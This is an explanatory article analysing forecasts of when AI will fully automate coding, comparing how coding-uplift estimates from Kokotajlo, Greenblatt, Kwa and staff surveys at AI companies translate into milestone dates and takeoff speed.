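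| Present coding uplift | Doublings needed | Months if doubling takes 3.5 months | Months if it takes 5 | Months if it takes 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 31 | 44 | 71 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2x | 4.25 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

The doubling time affects the forecast date most. Halving it cuts the wait from 21 months to under 11, whereas halving the present value of uplift minus one adds only one doubling, or five months. The starting value matters as much only if one takes 1.04x literally, because uplift minus one is then so close to zero that a small error changes it several-fold. Starting values of 1.2x and 2x are very different estimates of how much AI helps programmers, but they give dates only a year apart, compared with 19 months for doubling times of 3.5 and 8 months.

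The formula can't describe a slowdown. With the 0.84x uplift from METR's first trial as the starting point, uplift minus one is negative, and no number of doublings will make it positive. The method therefore has to assume that AI already helped at the start of the trend.

In the full model, the present uplift and its doubling time determine how quickly AI takes over coding tasks as it becomes more capable. From this, the forecasters work out the capability needed for the milestone. The doubling time shortens as AI approaches full automation. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gives a median of October 2027 and an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031, according to results quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's post. That median is about seven months earlier than the simple calculation's. All of these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

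### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt has published several estimates that look similar but measure different things. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he estimated a serial speed-up of about 1.6x for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4x at the start of the year. "Engineering" here includes deciding what to build, designing the code and coordinating with other engineers. It is broader than coding but narrower than all research labour.

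He guessed that overall AI progress was only 1.15x to 1.2x as fast, assuming that perhaps 60% to 80% of it comes from better algorithms. Days later, after the announcement, Redwood Research published his revised guesses of 1.75x for engineering and 1.55x for all research labour. The private 1.7x figure that Kokotajlo uses is also for all research labour.

The rise from 1.4x to 1.6x in three months implies that the gain above 1x doubles every 5.1 months, almost exactly Kokotajlo's figure. The match is not independent support, because Kokotajlo was partly deferring to Greenblatt. The estimate is also sensitive to rounding. If the true values were 1.45x and 1.55x, the doubling time would be more than ten months.

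### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa's model, from February 2026, has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and he spent about 15 hours on it. It starts from f, the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. AI does these tasks so fast that they take up no human time, people do the rest, and the labour uplift follows Amdahl's law:

labour uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Kwa assumed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, based on other models and on asking around, which gives an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. This is a parallel uplift for all research labour, whereas the uplift he calculated in July from Anthropic's code output, about 2.8x in his simplest model, is serial. Under the square-root rule, a parallel uplift of 2x equals a serial uplift of 1.41x, so the gap between his two estimates is wider than it looks. Some of the gap could be real, because Anthropic had better models by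 July.

In the model, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumed that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 for automation to rise from 50% to 73%. His median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

Kwa's assumptions lead to the same growth rule as the AI Futures Project's. Under Amdahl's law, uplift minus one equals f ÷ (1 − f), and on his curve this ratio grows exponentially as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate. He assumed that software efficiency grew 5x a year and compute 2.6x, so effective compute grew 13x a year. At that pace, uplift minus one doubles every 5 to 14 months, with a middle value of about 9. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range.

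The dates aren't directly comparable, because 99% automation means a labour uplift of 100x, while a 20x uplift needs only 95%. But the same factors matter most in both models. In METR's sensitivity analysis, the date depends most on how quickly capability turns into automation and how steeply the returns to software research diminish, and only modestly on the share of tasks automated in January 2026.

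### Mixing up the inputs

The last column of this table converts each estimate to a progress multiplier. The conversion for Kokotajlo's estimate assumes that coding is half of research labour and that the labour exponent is 0.5. The other conversions are the forecasters' own.

| Estimate | What it measures | Value | Approximate progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Coding uplift | 2x | 1.15x |
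| Greenblatt, early April 2026 | Serial uplift in research engineering | 1.6x | 1.2x to 1.3x |
| Greenblatt, after the Mythos Preview announcement | Serial uplift in all research labour | 1.55x | 1.27x |
| Greenblatt, private, cited in August 2026 | Uplift in all research labour (taken here as serial) | 1.7x | 1.34x |
| Kwa, for January 2026 | Parallel uplift in all research labour | 1.33x to 2x | 1.03x to 1.27x |

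Kokotajlo's 2x is the highest number in the value column, but it implies one of the lower progress multipliers, with software improving only about 15% faster than it would without AI. A forecaster who entered 2x as the progress multiplier would model software as improving twice as fast.

The opposite mistake, using the speedup in overall AI progress in place of the engineering speedup, delays the forecast milestone. With a five-month doubling time, Greenblatt's 1.6x for engineering puts the Automated Coder 25 months away. His 1.2x for overall AI progress would put it 33 months away, though both numbers reflect the same beliefs about the same companies.

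The largest error comes from asking people how much longer their current work would take without AI. Greenblatt thought the answer in April might be from 3x to 20x, because engineers have moved towards tasks that suit AI. At the top of that range, the formula would imply that the Automated Coder exists now.

### How good is the trend?

The doubling time has the most influence on the date, and it comes from two surveys at one company. The first took the median answer of people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. The second gave a geometric mean of 4x. It is probably the March 2026 poll that Anthropic describes for Mythos Preview, which covered 130 people from across its research teams and also had a median of around 4x. Switching from the median to the geometric mean therefore seems to have mattered little. Surveying a broader group instead of heavy users should, if anything,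 have made the growth look smaller. But the surveys asked about productivity or output in general, and the forecasters treat the answers as coding uplift.

The choice of the first survey matters more. Anthropic's staff had reported 1.5x in August 2025, a month before the survey that gave 1.25x. Starting from 1.5x lengthens the doubling time from 3.5 months to 5, with the same allowance of about five months for Mythos Preview being ahead of trend. Starting from the 2x reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 lengthens it to a little over 6 months. The median didn't rise between that survey and the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

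People outside Anthropic reported slower growth. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median value uplift rose from 1.3x in March 2025 to 2x in March 2026, so the uplift above 1x doubled about every 7 months. Respondents expected 2.5x by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of over 20 months. If coding uplift at AI companies grew at that slower rate, going from 2x to 20x would take more than seven years.

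Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that the trend is still informative unless their bias has grown significantly. This is right if they always exaggerate the gain above 1x by the same factor. If the true gains were a third of those reported, uplift rose from 1.08x to 2x, and the gain doubled the same number of times. The argument fails if they exaggerate total uplift by a constant factor, as the correction from METR's first trial assumes. Dividing the reported 1.25x by 1.5 gives 0.83x, which is a slowdown, and the formula can't count doublings from a negative gain.

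A moderate increase in bias between the surveys would change the forecast little. If the first survey was accurate and staff reported twice their true gain in the second, the doubling time would be just under 5 months, close to what Kokotajlo uses. The 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in autumn 2026, after the August forecast, continues the steep trend, with nearly two more doublings since April. But it also shows why he discounts the reported level, since 12x taken at face value would leave only about four months to the milestone.

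Kokotajlo finds it somewhat reassuring that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave him similar dates, since he guessed the parameters without working out the results first. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the forecasters acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters. He makes his own forecast later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same with the *AI 2027* model, moving its December 2028 median for the superhuman coder to 2030, and now thinks that adjustment was right.

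### Does 20x mean that AI can code alone?

The exact endpoint has little effect on the date, since using the full model's 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised the more basic objection that a speed-up of human programmers, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without them.

Suppose a project has 20 equally long tasks, and AI does 19 of them instantly. The engineers finish 20x as fast, but if the company fires them, nobody can do the last task. Uplift measures only the speed with engineers, so even a 20x uplift doesn't show that AI meets the definition of the Automated Coder, which depends on what happens without them.

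The reply was that AI is continuously taking over more of the coding, so uplift is a valid proxy for how close it is to doing everything. The reader agreed that the two probably go together to some degree but thought the proxy could fail in either direction. Top programmers might get far beyond 32x uplift before any manager can rely on AI alone. Or programmers' gains might level off while managers increasingly ask AI for software directly, and then the milestone would arrive at a lower uplift. The reader suggested checking how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully ship software.

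Whether AI will eventually automate every coding task is an assumption in these models. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve approaches 105% of coding tasks by default, so it eventually passes 100%. The model's forecasters consider it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important coding task. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. His own curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, an assumption he describes as deliberately conservative.

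### Speed after the milestone

A 20x coding uplift isn't enough to predict how fast research will go once AI does all the coding. If coding is half of research labour and AI helps with nothing else, a 20x speedup in coding makes labour as a whole 1.9x as fast and software progress about 1.4x as fast. *AI 2027* assumed a 5x speedup for its somewhat stronger superhuman coder, mainly because it expected such an AI to get much more out of each experiment, and today's coding uplift is little evidence of whether that will happen.

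The AI Futures Model therefore has a separate phase after the Automated Coder, in which progress depends heavily on how quickly AI gains research taste. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of that speed after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, an organization that tests the research taste of AI models. The forecasters also began to count the time needed to train a new model with each round of better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, set a minimum of six months for this phase in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model might omit.

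Kwa leaves superhuman research taste out of his model. He says that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if such taste makes AI development far more efficient. An uplift study that measured only coding would not detect this efficiency gain, even if its estimate of the coding speed-up were exactly right.
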